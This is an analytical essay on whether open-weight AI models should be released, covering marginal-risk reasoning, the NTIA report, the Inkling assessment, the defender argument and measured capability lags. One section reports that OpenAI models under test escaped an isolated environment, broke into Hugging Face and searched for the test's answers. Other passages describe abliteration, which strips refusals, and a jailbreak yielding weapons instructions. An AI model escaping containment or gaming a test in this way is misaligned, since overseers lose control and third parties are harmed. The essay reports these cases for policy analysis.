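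Estimates of added risk depend on the baseline, as one for biological weapons illustrates. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a post on the LessWrong forum, estimates that publishing models that could significantly help amateurs make such weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. That figure is an average over many possible futures, in most of which nothing happens. The baseline is a world in which nobody publishes such a model and hosted models have high-quality safeguards. The post reasons that COVID-19 killed around 30 million people and that publication would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. Since 0.1% of 30 million is 30,000, the total depends heavily on how far the increase exceeds 0.1% and on the chance of something worse than COVID-19. The post calls its estimate quite uncertain.

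Suppose that one company has published such a model and a second is about to publish an equal one. The second release adds almost no risk to the new baseline, even though terrorists could use either model. Every company after the first could truthfully report a small marginal risk.

The LessWrong author nevertheless thinks that the benefits of such a release probably outweigh the deaths. Open weights help researchers outside the companies study how people might lose control of AI, which the author considers a much larger danger. But the author would not campaign for publication, because the expected number of deaths is large and the benefit is uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues leave this weighing of benefits against harms out of their procedure, and say it is therefore not a complete method for deciding on a release.

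### The NTIA report

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that asked the Commerce Department for a report on open weights. One of the department's agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), did the work and received 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

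- it is greater with open weights than with closed models of the same kind;
- it is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models that are smaller or less capable of serious harm;
- it comes from future releases, over and above the models whose weights are already public.

A risk therefore has to exceed several baselines at once. The invented model above easily meets the first two conditions, as long as hosted safeguards work, but meets the third by only two points. NTIA includes the third condition because nobody can "un-release" weights, so a restriction will work best on models that are not yet public.

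The executive order's definition also excluded models with fewer than about ten billion parameters. NTIA acknowledges that people use models well below that size to make child abuse images and fake sexual images. Its analysis therefore covers the large language models whose added risk was hardest to establish, and largely leaves out the image generators for which Kapoor and colleagues had found the clearest evidence of added risk.

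NTIA recommended that the government should not restrict open weights "at this time" but should monitor them. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. A ban would also have hampered research the government could learn from, and might have driven investment and skilled people to more permissive countries. If those countries kept publishing weights, Americans would still face the risk. NTIA also rejected simply promoting openness, because that would have left the government less able to understand or respond to the risks.

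In the monitoring NTIA describes, officials would choose indicators for each risk, set a threshold for each indicator and draw up possible responses, up to a ban on publishing a class of weights. They would seek audits of leading closed models to forecast what open models will later be able to do. They would also track the "policymaking runway", the time from when a closed model gains an ability to when an open model matches it. Although NTIA accepted the marginal-risk position, it wanted the government to set criteria for which models should be tested before their weights are published.

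NTIA admitted that, under the plan, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had released a model with the dangerous ability. It also conceded that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks, and the policy of waiting for evidence depended on that capacity.

At least one of its findings was soon in doubt. In July 2024 NTIA wrote that no existing model gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than people could get from the internet. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. Anthropic was expressing uncertainty about a hosted model, but its statement concerned the sort of ability NTIA had hoped to anticipate.

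### The Inkling assessment

In July 2026 Thinking Machines had to decide whether to publish the weights of two language models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Because neither was among the most capable models available, the company mainly asked whether publication would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, which is the comparison in the third row of the table.

It began with its own tests, in three groups. The first measured the models' knowledge of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. The second consisted of direct requests for harmful content and tasks in which the model operates software tools. The third paired harmful prompts with innocent ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio, so that a model could not do well by refusing everything. In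 all three groups the results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for ways to make it break the company's usage rules. Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide or eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when someone was testing it. According to Thinking Machines, none of them found that Inkling's abilities would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond what existing open models already allow, or, where safeguards mattered, that its safeguards were meaningfully weaker.

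Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them through its weapons and hacking tests. These versions were still comparable to existing open models. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk, and released them.

This is a serious effort that went beyond comparison. The company calls a finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", and says it also considered whether Inkling might make an existing capability easier to use. Ease of use matters for a model that accepts images and sound, because someone who could not describe a failed experiment in words might photograph it and ask what went wrong.

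The result still warrants caution because the post describes only training the models to stop refusing, while a full worst-case fine-tuning test would also train them on the dangerous tasks. The post also gives no scores and does not name the comparison models Thinking Machines used, so a reader cannot tell whether "comparable" means slightly weaker or slightly stronger.

The baseline of existing open models is open to question because it depends on how careful their developers were, and hardly any of them had reported a worst-case test like OpenAI's for gpt-oss. Even if Thinking Machines is right that Inkling added nothing to the existing danger, that danger could still be too high. The company expects its own answer to change as its models approach the frontier.

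### How small increases add up

A model found to cause no material increase in risk may still cause a small one. Tse and colleagues, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that small increases across successive releases can compound into a large one even if each release looks acceptable alone. Suppose that every developer may publish a model up to 5% riskier than the most dangerous open model before it. If each release adds the full 5%, the risk reaches 1.80 times its original level after twelve releases (1.05^12) and more than three times after 24, though every developer has followed the rule.

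Testers would find it hard to notice any single step. In the invented trial, a 5% increase would raise the share of volunteers who finish from 30% to 31.5%. By the usual statistical standards, testers would need about 15,000 volunteers in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. With 100 in each, they would usually report no significant difference. They could report that for twelve such increases in a row while the share who finish rose from 30% to 54%.

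The arithmetic shows what such a rule permits, but actual releases may differ. Some will add nothing, and others will add well over 5%. Improved defences could also reduce the damage that each successful attacker does. To address the general worry, Tse and colleagues ask developers to review periodically whether the accumulated trend has changed the level at which a release is acceptable.

A single careless release can raise the baseline for added risk as much as many small steps. If one company publishes an untested model that is 40% more dangerous than any earlier open model, the next company's equally dangerous model adds no risk by comparison. With hosted models, the baseline can come down again. When Anthropic cut off Fable 5, nobody could use it as an alternative any longer. Published weights stay available, so the baseline they set can hardly fall.

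Because a release is permanent, even people who accept the marginal-risk position have reason to want strict testing, at least for any model that would exceed everything already open. Later releases will look harmless compared with that model, so a mistake in releasing it does the most harm. The position also gives companies a reason to wait, since a company that would have to withhold its model today could publish it next month if a less scrupulous rival released a comparable one first.

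*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines this reasoning in AI companies' safety policies, where it can be used to justify relaxing precautions that a rival has already relaxed. GovAI argues that doing so leaves total risk unchanged only under certain conditions. Accidents are a clear exception, because a model that gives bad health advice will harm more people as more people use it, whatever its rivals do. Even where the conditions hold, standards may erode. Many companies could lower their precautions at once after one does, or risk could rise so gradually that nobody reacts.

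### Fixed baselines and the defenders' answers

Some critics would keep the comparison but hold the baseline constant. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as a world with only the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Its review found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline they meant. If developers shift towards the post-AI baseline, every model could appear safe while the cumulative risk became unacceptable, so the paper recommends that they state which baseline they are using. In the invented trial, the twelfth model would add about 3 points over the model before it and 44 points over web search.

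A government could go further and cap the total increase in risk from open models, for example at 25% above the level on a chosen date. If each release raised the existing risk by 5%, the first four would be allowed, for a total increase of 22%. The fifth would bring the total to 28%, so that model would have to stay closed.

*marginal risk is bs*, another LessWrong post, objects to the whole approach on moral grounds. Its author grants that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a reasonable excuse, but doubts that many people would accept it from someone who is putting everyone's life at risk. The author also calls the reasoning anti-cooperative, because developers ought to be agreeing with each other not to build systems with unacceptable risks. The author objects to making this reasoning normal policy, and says the post is not a criticism of individual companies that decide this way.

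Defenders have a good objection to the cap. If a company in a country without a cap publishes a model over the limit, a law-abiding developer with an equal model must still withhold it. Withholding it no longer protects anyone from deliberate misuse, and its would-be users lose the benefits. NTIA warns against this kind of result, saying that open models should not face restrictions unduly stricter than those on alternatives with a similar balance of risk and benefit.

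Defenders can also say that accumulated risk calls for a different remedy. Kapoor and colleagues suggest strengthening attackers' targets, and NTIA mentions better email filters and, where a model could help someone make a dangerous object, controls on the physical materials. Such measures work against every model, including those already published, which limits on future releases cannot affect. But they take time and money, and until they are in place each new release can still add to the danger.

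The more careful defenders also avoid the crude version of the argument. NTIA says explicitly that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. The remaining dispute is mostly over who should be responsible for the total risk. A company can estimate the risk its own release adds, but it cannot limit the total because it controls only its own models. A cap would require an authority able to bind developers in every country that produces capable models, and none exists.

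A developer needs no such authority to report both figures. It could test its model against the best existing open models, to show whether withholding it would help, and against web search or another fixed baseline, to show how far open models have come. Thinking Machines reported only the first comparison for Inkling.

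## The reply that open models help defenders

According to the marginal-risk reply, a release may add little to existing dangers. Many supporters of open weights go further and claim that publishing weights makes people safer. If they are right, a long test before release has a safety drawback as well as a financial cost, because defenders have to wait for the model too.

The best-known statement of this view is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter against restrictions signed by technology companies. Fortune (2026) counted 25 signatories when the letter came out on July 24, including Nvidia and Palantir. By August 3, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Google, Meta and OpenAI.

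Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories say that open weights let small firms and universities build on advanced models, keep customers from depending on one supplier and bring down prices. Their safety argument takes up two paragraphs. They say that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks. A wide community of researchers can examine an open model, find its flaws and develop safeguards, much as programmers do with open-source software. They add that closed models can fail or be broken into without outsiders noticing, and that a society relying on a few of them has single points of failure.

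The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that altered versions are hard to trace. They object to prohibition and speak well of evaluation and red-teaming, so a supporter of stricter testing could accept much of the letter. But they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while testing before an irreversible release is meant to prevent harm before anyone suffers it.

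The number of signatures is weak evidence. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and many other signatories host these models or build products on them. OpenAI and Google have more to lose from free competitors, but they also publish open models.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The best concrete evidence for the letter's claim about defenders comes from Hugging Face, one of the signatories. On July 16 the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on a machine that processes uploads, then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

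Hugging Face did not yet know whose agent it was. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that its models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking ability. The company had reduced the models' refusals and left out its usual classifiers to measure the most they could do. The models escaped the isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, then searched Hugging Face's database for the test's answers.

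Hugging Face's staff first sent a log of more than 17,000 actions to leading hosted models to work out which credentials the agent had touched and which activity was a decoy. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. The models included Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), which cites the company's later technical account.

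The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on their own machines. They finished in hours an analysis they say usually takes days. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes their finding that open-weight models, GLM-5.2 in particular, deciphered most of the code that the agent had encrypted and split into pieces. Running the model in-house also meant no stolen credentials left the company.

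This is good evidence that hosted safeguards can hinder defenders. In CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London says that a safety regime puts defenders at a disadvantage if it restricts them while attackers can still get capable models. Anthropic's recall of Fable 5 may have added to the problem, since the model returned with a stricter classifier that may have been among the safeguards that stopped Hugging Face.

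The case gives less support for publishing the most capable models, because GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job without quite matching the best hosted models. A strict testing rule would have hurt Hugging Face only if GLM-5.2 had failed the test or had still been in testing. Delay is a realistic worry, since Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only the month before and two more months of testing would have left Hugging Face with an older model.

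Hosted models might also have done the work if their providers had known who was asking. After the incident, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted security teams. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, told CNA that American developers should adopt this kind of controlled access and keep their safeguards. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but said this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further, writing that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions, "especially open ones".

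With vetted access, a team has to get approval before it is attacked and has to send its logs to the provider. Open weights avoid both drawbacks, but they also require preparation. Hugging Face's business is AI models, and a small hospital in the same position would probably not have had the hardware or staff to run GLM-5.2.

### What researchers learn from open weights

Published research offers one way to check the claim that models become safer when more people can examine them. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) compares 258 papers that used open language models in ways that required the weights with 137 papers that used closed models. Researchers using closed models almost only sent prompts and studied the answers. Those with weights also retrained models on new data, compressed them, combined them and examined their internal workings.

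Developers could allow more of this through their APIs, but Miller and colleagues point out that developers have commercial reasons to limit access. Developers also retire old versions of hosted models, and then nobody can repeat experiments on them.

The comparison shows what researchers can do with weights, but it provides little evidence of how much the results improved anyone's safety. Most of the open models in it had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models. Much of this research could therefore continue even if nobody published the weights of a leading model.

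Thinking Machines says that researchers understand how shallow refusals are only because they could study open weights. It cites Arditi and colleagues, who traced refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity, a pattern that anyone with the weights can suppress. It also cites Qi and colleagues, who found that safety training acts mostly on the first few words of an answer. Developers of hosted models can use these findings too, since they also rely on refusal training.

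People who want a model without refusals can use the same findings. Hobbyists turned the work on refusal into a technique called abliteration. A search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

Outsiders who discover a flaw also have to reach someone who will fix it. The security company Mindgard jailbroke Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi 2.6 and, over a week, got it to give instructions for making bombs and nerve agents. Mindgard told CBS News that it had alerted Moonshot and had heard nothing back.

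Thinking Machines suggests giving vetted safety researchers full access to a model's internals before the public gets the weights. This would keep much of the research benefit, at least for researchers the developer approves. A graduate student with no connections to the company, or a critic of it, might be better off with public weights.

### Accidents inside the leading companies

The suspension of Fable 5 is the clearest support for the letter's warning about single points of failure. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent similar action against open models. The main safety advantage of hosting is that a model can be withdrawn, but this also makes a hosted model a single point of failure. A business can protect itself by keeping an open model as a backup, but that model only has to be good enough to keep the business running.

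Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and writes as antirez, thinks the greater danger lies inside the closed companies. In a reply to Amodei, he calls open-weight models the mildest of AI's risks. He expects the first serious incident to happen in a leading laboratory, while staff are testing a new model or when someone with early access does something wrong. He argues that open models come out after testing and after the public has used similarly capable hosted models for some time.

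The intrusion at Hugging Face fits his prediction. A rule about testing before release would not have covered one of the models involved, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The damage happened during a test, so stricter testing can be dangerous if developers don't contain it properly.

OpenAI still held the weights, so it could afterwards deactivate and encrypt the prototype and restrict researchers' access to it. Sanfilippo's prediction is also almost certain to come true, because new capabilities nearly always appear inside the leading companies first. But we can know where the first accident will happen without knowing how much harm will follow once thousands of other people have a comparable model.

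Sanfilippo thinks no company should be able to decide alone whether its model is safe enough, and he wants governments to recognise an international safety organisation with experts from all over the world.

### Cybersecurity, where repairs exist but many people don't install them

In cybersecurity, when a model finds a flaw in a program, the maker can repair it permanently, and attackers can no longer use it against anyone who installs the update. Open weights let more people look for flaws. Aspen Digital reports that a researcher has already used Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 to discover new vulnerabilities in real software. An attacker could have found them with the same model.

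Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, explain why attackers may gain a great deal from AI agents. Tailoring an attack to one victim used to require scarce experts, so criminals did it only for valuable targets and sent everyone else crude automated attacks. AI agents can tailor attacks to thousands of victims, and the criminals profit even if only a few succeed. Since safeguards won't stop attackers who control an open-weight model, Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders need AI agents that can hack as well.

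Many defenders will struggle to use open models. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, have few security staff and are slow to adopt good practice. A large bank may use AI to find and fix flaws in a program within days while a local council runs the same program unrepaired for years.

An invented example shows how much timing matters. Suppose that 100,000 organisations use a program with a serious flaw that a new model can find. Of these, 20,000 never install updates. Of the other 80,000, half install a repair in the first month after it is issued, half of the rest in the second month, and so on. If everyone gets the model on the same day, all 100,000 organisations are exposed at the start. If the program's maker gets it three months early and issues a repair at once, 30,000 are still exposed when attackers get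 the model. With six months, about 21,000 are. The first three months of head start protect 70,000 organisations, but the next three protect fewer than 9,000 more, because most of those left never update.

Developers have begun to create such head starts. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for instance, gave trusted organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview. AISI likewise describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare. Sanfilippo objects that volunteers who maintain open-source software are often outside these programmes, so they miss flaws they could have found, while well-funded attackers can train open models further for hacking. His objection would be much weaker if the programmes admitted the maintainers of widely used software.

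Expert opinion does not settle whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. The experts surveyed for *Frontier AI’s Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) expected AI to help attackers more, though they thought the gap would narrow. The survey predates Mythos Preview, and the coding agent tested alongside it was still poor at writing exploits. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, concludes that the advantage is "not predetermined" and depends on the tool and on how people develop and deploy it.

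### Biology, where defence takes years

In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He rejects the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His example is again a weaponised virus. To illustrate the speed of defence, he points to Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines. The first vaccines were ready exceptionally fast, within a year of the outbreak, but vaccinating most of the world took more than another year.

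A software company can write a fix once and copy it to every computer at almost no cost, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and a dose for each person. Using an open model to find a virus's weak point sooner would shorten only part of the work of developing and delivering a vaccine.

Biology also differs from cybersecurity in who the defenders are. Anyone with a computer has to defend it, so millions of people might benefit from a downloadable security model. Vaccine makers, public health agencies and specialist laboratories are few enough for a developer to vet, and they could use a hosted model. So the claim that defenders need public weights is much weaker in biology. Hosting also lets the developer watch for misuse. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development.

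Sanfilippo replies that developers can leave dangerous branches of biology out of the training data and still produce a useful model. Users could paste the missing science into their prompts, but he thinks the limit on how much text a model can process at once is a strong protection. Thinking Machines also sees promise in filtering the data, though it warns that a capable model might work out what its developer removed. If filtering succeeds, it answers much of Amodei's objection. But the filtered model would also be of little use for developing defences against the same viruses, so the letter's argument about comparable capabilities wouldn't apply to it.

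### Finding out who gains more

The tests that Amodei proposes can measure how much a model helps an attacker. But the balance between attack and defence also depends on how quickly a council installs an update or a factory starts making a vaccine, which the tests cannot measure.

In cybersecurity, researchers could track what happens after a capable open model is released. If it helps defenders more than attackers, ordinary organisations should fix flaws faster, and attackers should break in less often through flaws that already have a patch. Better hosted models could produce the same improvement, so researchers would have to compare organisations that use the open model with similar ones that don't. They would also need to know which models attackers use, which is hard to establish. Hugging Face, for example, could not tell at first whether the agent in its systems ran on a jailbroken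 hosted model or an open-weight one.

A controlled trial could test the letter's claim more directly. One team would use an open model to attack a simulated network while another used the same model to defend it. The researchers would then repeat the exercise with defenders who had only vetted access to a hosted model. If the defenders did equally well, they would not need public weights for this purpose. If blocked requests or slow approval held them back, as happened to Hugging Face, the signatories' argument would be stronger.

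Waiting for real incidents to settle the question would be irresponsible in biology. Researchers can test whether models help volunteers with harmless stand-ins for the difficult steps, and health agencies can run exercises that time their response from the first case to the first doses. A head start would help defenders only if it were long compared with that response time. Three months was enough to protect most of the organisations in the software example, but it is far too short to develop and distribute a vaccine.

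## How long closed models stay ahead of open ones

Early access protects defenders only until somebody publishes weights as capable as the best hosted models. Many people expect this to happen within months whatever any one developer decides, so a company that holds back its model would only delay the danger. If they are right, the length of that delay determines how long software makers and health agencies have to prepare, and limits the harm a single release can add.

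Some commentators conclude that restraint has become pointless. In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) discussed a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* quotes the agencies on when AI will transform hacking and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

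In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner, a policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, argues that the cost of training the best model of the day keeps rising, but the cost of reproducing a given level of ability falls steeply once someone has reached it. Toner thinks governments can realistically track who is able to build the next leading model, because that takes an enormous computing cluster. Keeping AI help with smallpox away from novices is much harder in Toner's view, because every year more people can afford to build a model capable of giving it.

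She says that a task that needs a world-class cluster today will often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the delay at a year or less, in a finding on its *Open-weight models* page that compares the best models of each period with those that fit on consumer hardware. Nuclear controls don't face this problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that they were somewhat enforceable because a bomb depends on enriched uranium, and even so they took decades of diplomacy.

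Even as costs fall, somebody still has to train a model and publish it before a criminal can get it. Companies make that decision, and governments can influence it.

### What the delay is for

Toner calls the delay an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. Her suggestions include training the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. A year earlier, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had also urged governments to reduce the harm AI abilities do as they spread, because limiting the spread gets harder as the number of developers grows and blocks good uses along with bad ones.

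Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access to an ability, and Toner approves of the present pattern, in which the newest models stay private and open equivalents follow later. Researchers can lengthen it by giving earlier warning, for example by running trials that measure how much a new model helps novices. Testing before release can do both, so her essay supports stricter testing even though it opposes long-term nonproliferation. She admits that the buffer may prove too short, and that someone may find a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking.

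In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated that closed models were about six months ahead of open ones and said the gap had been that size for several years. He would not campaign to restrict open weights, because he expects a costly hack or a small biological attack to frighten governments into banning them well before a catastrophe.

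Under this plan, a ban could not recall the model that criminals used in the first attack. It could only prevent the release of stronger ones. The plan is therefore reasonable if each generation of models is slightly more dangerous than the last, but much less so if one is far more dangerous. Alexander acknowledges a version of this risk for biology, where attacks are so rare that AI might improve enormously before anyone attempts a small one.

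### Measuring the lag in hacking

In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in cybersecurity. For a given open model, it finds a closed model that performs about as well and counts the months between their releases. It used 70 of its 96 short tasks so that it could compare the results with older tests. The tasks fall into four difficulty levels, with 18, 25, 19 and 8 tasks from easiest to hardest. The hardest level calls for more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process, per attempt.

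At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests in 2025, open models were six to ten months behind closed ones.

The lag was longer on the 32-step simulated corporate network. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the strongest hacking model even when it was new. DeepSeek's lag on this test therefore exceeds seven months, and AISI's headline range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek.

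AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks, and because a model may stall either from a lack of hacking skill or from losing track of a long plan. The networks also lack active defenders and security alarms. But AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated attempts may make up for some of its unreliability, but not if it lacks a skill that the attack requires.

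Other testers have reached similar figures with different methods. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also matched the model's hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research, which used 291 tasks and found open models about 5.7 months behind. The most recent estimate, Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), places Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 where the best closed models stood six to seven months earlier. It uses Epoch AI's cyber index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test how well a model writes exploits. Because AISI used different tasks, comparing its estimate with Lee and Barry's does not show whether the lag grew between July and October.

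All these figures cover only abilities that open models have already matched. AISI warns that its result does not predict when they will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large gains in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. At their old pace, open models would need roughly seven months on top of the usual four to seven to match it. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest closed models. A developer of open models may still make a similar jump and shorten the wait.

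### Measuring the lag in general ability

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured the lag across many subjects with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from a large number of benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, they took the best open model then available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. An earlier Epoch estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

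The estimated lag depends on what counts as "not significantly better." Index scores are uncertain, so Edwards and Emberson recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results. They treated an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5 at 150.0 but below Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model from November 2025, at 153.5. Under the 5% rule it might still count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, because the margins of error overlap. If the open model's score has to be higher, the average lag grows to six months.

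CAISI also puts the lag at six months, since it found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a researcher's own calculation from the Artificial Analysis index, is at the low end, with GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4. It also notes that the best closed model available, Claude Fable 5, was much further ahead in score. When the leading models are improving fast, a lag of a few months can therefore mean a large difference in ability.

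Edwards and Emberson think their estimate may be too low, because companies do not always release their best closed models and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares the two kinds of benchmark and concludes that public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private benchmarks may overstate the lag, because testers often reach open models through outside hosting companies that may run them badly.

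### Why the lag depends on the task

The lag can almost vanish on easy tests, because a test can't separate the leading models once most of them answer nearly everything correctly. When CAISI tested several models on graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview 93%. The gap was much wider on a benchmark of building exploits for flaws in Google's Chrome browser, where GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%.

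Developers can also train towards public tests, deliberately or not. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished CAISI benchmark in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark suspects something similar of Kimi K3, which had strong scores but showed signs of brittleness. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with these developers, but CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 raises the same concern. Some developers may also catch up by distillation, training their model on a rival's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links distillation to K3's weaker hacking results.

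Small differences in reliability matter more on long tasks. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model cannot recover from a mistake. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 52% of its attempts, while one that does so 95% of the time finishes only 19%. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security testing company Irregular, attributes the remaining gap less to knowledge of cybersecurity than to reliability over long operations. Irregular also thinks this gap may be shrinking.

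Open models may therefore match closed ones on benchmarks long before they match them in practical use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, published by the consultancy SemiAnalysis, that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work after its celebrated release in January 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic commercially successful. The claim about R1 is surely an exaggeration, but the comparison suggests a delay of around a year and a half between impressive scores and serious commercial use.

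The lead of closed models varies across tests of realistic attacks. In the autumn of 2026, the security company Hacktron asked five models to adapt a known attack to a realistic web server, as described in its *php2shell*. Both closed models succeeded and all three open ones failed, though this was a single task in a vendor's own test. The testing company Vals found a smaller gap on two simulated company networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which summarises a WIRED article. A restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the goals at $17 to $46 a run, and an open DeepSeek model met 73% at $2 to $3 a run. The gap was wider on the harder network, where the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 goals and the DeepSeek model met 21.

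An attacker does not always need the best model. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. The lead of closed models makes little difference for this task, because the open model can already do it.

The evidence on biology is much thinner. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an assessment by SaferAI that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind on both cyber and biology tasks. CAISI tested how often GLM-5.2 refused sensitive biological questions and how detailed its answers were, but not whether the answers were correct.

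General scores are a poor substitute for tests of biological skill. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and could not rule out that it might help with weapons. In the data that Edwards and Emberson used, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 passed Opus 4's general score two months later. If general ability tracked biological skill closely, the buffer would have ended before most of the countermeasures on Toner's list had begun. But Qwen3 may well have had less knowledge of laboratory work than Opus 4, and its general score does not show whether it did.

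### The worked example with a deadline

The worked example allowed 24 months of damage from a published model, or six if another company would have published an equal one by then. The same correction works for any date, so let T be the number of months until an equal capability becomes freely available. With the other numbers unchanged, the test saves an expected 0.3 million dollars for each month of harm and costs 2 million, so for any T up to 24:

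net result of testing = 0.3 × T − 2

The break-even point is still about 6.7 months, and the measured lags fall on both sides of that line.

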